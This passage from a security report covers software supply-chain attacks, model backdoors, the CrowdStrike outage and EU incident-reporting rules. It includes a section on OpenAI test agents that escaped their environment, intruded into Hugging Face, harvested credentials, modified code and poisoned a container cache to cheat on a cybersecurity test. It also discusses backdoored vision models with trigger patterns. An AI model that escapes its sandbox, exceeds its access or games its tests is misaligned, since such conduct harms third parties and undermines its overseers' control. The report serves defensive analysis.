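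The project's official build system produced the first two of the four bad releases, so they had valid provenance attestations. The attestations correctly identified the build system but couldn't show that someone had tampered with it. They did help investigators work out how the attackers had got in. The package had about 60 million downloads over its lifetime, but far fewer people would have installed these releases.

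The miner used its victims' processors but did not change their models. With the same access, the attackers could have altered the training code to add a backdoor to every model customers trained.

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source tool that searches software for security flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically on their build servers, where the altered version collected passwords and access tokens. One of the affected projects was LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many language models. The attackers used credentials stolen from LiteLLM to publish two malicious versions of the library, which searched users' computers for more credentials.

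This campaign is a reason for the camera company to run its security scanners on a machine without access to its signing service or update server. Otherwise, an attacker who compromised a scanner could use that access to release a malicious model.

### What gave the attacks away

The time it took to find these attacks varied from hours to more than two years.

| Case | Time from first known release to discovery | What led to the discovery |
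|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 9 months | The security company FireEye, a customer, investigated a break-in on its own network |
| ShadowHammer | About 7 months | Kaspersky searched for malicious code hidden in signed programs |
| Keenadu | About 28 months | Kaspersky was investigating Triada |
| Ultralytics | Less than a day | Users noticed that the package differed from its public source code |
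| LiteLLM | A few hours | A bug in the malware made a developer's computer run out of memory |

The two quick discoveries involved software with public source code and malware that used a lot of processing power or memory. The slower ones involved less noticeable code in products that outsiders couldn't easily inspect, and security companies, rather than the manufacturers, found the problem.

All of this malware left traces an investigator could look for, such as an extra file, an unexpected network connection or a suspicious instruction. The jacket backdoor leaves none of these, so it could easily stay hidden for longer than Keenadu.

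### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts base models for many companies, so an intruder there could affect a large number of products. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by stealing the solutions.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). It had also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. According to a later company timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets,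 Spaces or packages were affected.

According to OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also found 14 users' credentials with permission to write to Hugging Face, which could have let them alter those users' files. OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes new and altered datasets but no altered model.

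According to OpenAI, the agents modified source code in a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed and the branch deleted before the change reached a release or a production system. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the July timeline, says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes or branches. The review may not have counted the deleted branch, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

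METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, produced a third report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and that they focused on how the agents worked together. This was a different task from checking Hugging Face's stored models for changes.

The best available evidence therefore suggests that the intrusion did not alter any hosted model. Most of that evidence comes from the two companies involved, although both brought in outside specialists. A camera company that downloaded a base model that week could check for itself by comparing the file's hash with that of a copy from before 9 July or with the one in the publisher's signed manifest.

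OpenAI also reports an attack on its own systems in which the agents replaced a trusted container image in an internal cache, a server that keeps local copies of outside software. Anyone who then requested the trusted image by name could have received the replacement, although OpenAI found no evidence that another task had run it. The same attack would work equally well with models. The camera company might keep base models in a similar cache, so its training servers should check a signature or hash after every download, even from a machine inside the company.

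### CrowdStrike's faulty content file

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 involved no attacker. The company's Falcon software looks for signs of an attack on customers' computers, using a program called the sensor and separate content files with rules for recognizing suspicious activity.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files, which contained settings rather than code, were meant to respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike checked them with an automatic validator but did not release them in stages, and customers received them even if they had chosen an older sensor version.

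CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 input values, when the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble for months because every rule of that type accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that needed the 21st value, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read past the end of its list.

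The company's tests had missed the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The validator passed the new rule because it was built for a sensor that supplied 21 values. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' computers in March and April, which gave the engineers more confidence in the fifth release.

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute, more than 100 times the top speed in Amazon's example of a controlled rollout. Hospitals and airlines were among the organizations with major disruptions.

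Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others were restarting and crashing repeatedly. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to be back online. If the company had first released the file to a random 1% of computers, about 85,000 would have received it in the same period. By the rollout formula, a fault that crashes nearly every device is almost certain to produce a report in the first stage.

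CrowdStrike then made several changes:

- Its build tools check that the number of inputs matches the definition, and the sensor no longer reads beyond the end of the list.
- Automated tests try a specific value in every field, and each new rule goes through testing instead of only the first of its type.
- Content files go to a canary group and then to larger groups, with time between stages to look for problems.
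- Customers can choose when and where to install content updates.

The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

### How far the comparison with a model holds

A company can send out a model image, like a content file, without changing the program that reads it, so its developers may be tempted to skip the safeguards they use for code. Both kinds of file can also contain a fault that only a particular input reveals. CrowdStrike's four successful releases did not show that the 21st field would work, and months of ordinary pictures would not show how a model responds to the patterned jacket.

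A model update can fail in almost the same way as CrowdStrike's update. For example, a camera's software might have room for two answers, "person" and "no person", when a new model returns a third one for "dog". If the software doesn't check the number of answers, it might write the third into memory used for something else and crash. Checks like those CrowdStrike added could prevent this.

The comparison with CrowdStrike's faulty update fails for a backdoor, because a backdoored model has the right format and returns valid answers. The camera company can't test for every trigger the way CrowdStrike's engineers could have tested every field in the rule, because it has no list of possible triggers. A crash is also obvious within minutes, whereas a camera's failure to detect a person is not.

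CrowdStrike's machine learning models were part of its sensor, not content files, and went through the sensor's staged releases, so the incident isn't an example of a model escaping the safeguards for code. It does show what can happen when a company chooses safeguards by file type instead of by what a file can do to a device.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Most of these cases became public because a security company or a customer found something and chose to publish it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a legal duty for makers of connected products, including products that were already on sale. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

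- a vulnerability in the product that an attacker is actively exploiting
- a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in that could put malicious code into an update

A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also tell affected users.

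In the recall example, an engineer confirmed on day 1 that the jacket's pattern had made the camera miss a burglar. If that counts as an actively exploited vulnerability, the early warning would be due on day 2 and the fuller notification on day 4. The settings file that restored alerts on day 2 would probably count as a protective measure, so the final report would be due by day 16.

A backdoored model is less clearly a severe incident under the Act than ordinary malware would be. The Act's definition mentions malicious code, which the model's weights do not contain. But it also covers events that harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, and detecting people is the camera's main function. A faulty update might qualify for the same reason, even without an attacker. Regulators and courts have not yet settled these questions.

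The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could produce records of attacks that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. Companies would send these records to the authorities first, so researchers may see only published vulnerabilities and ENISA's periodic summaries of trends. The Act does not cover cars approved under the EU's separate vehicle rules, though cars are one of the main kinds of edge device.

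The reporting deadlines also start only when the maker learns of the problem. A company that treats each burglar its model misses as an ordinary error won't know it has anything to report, and a manufacturer that builds in its own backdoor is unlikely to report itself. Reports of poisoned weights will therefore depend on whether companies investigate unusual failures and keep the old models and training records needed to explain them.
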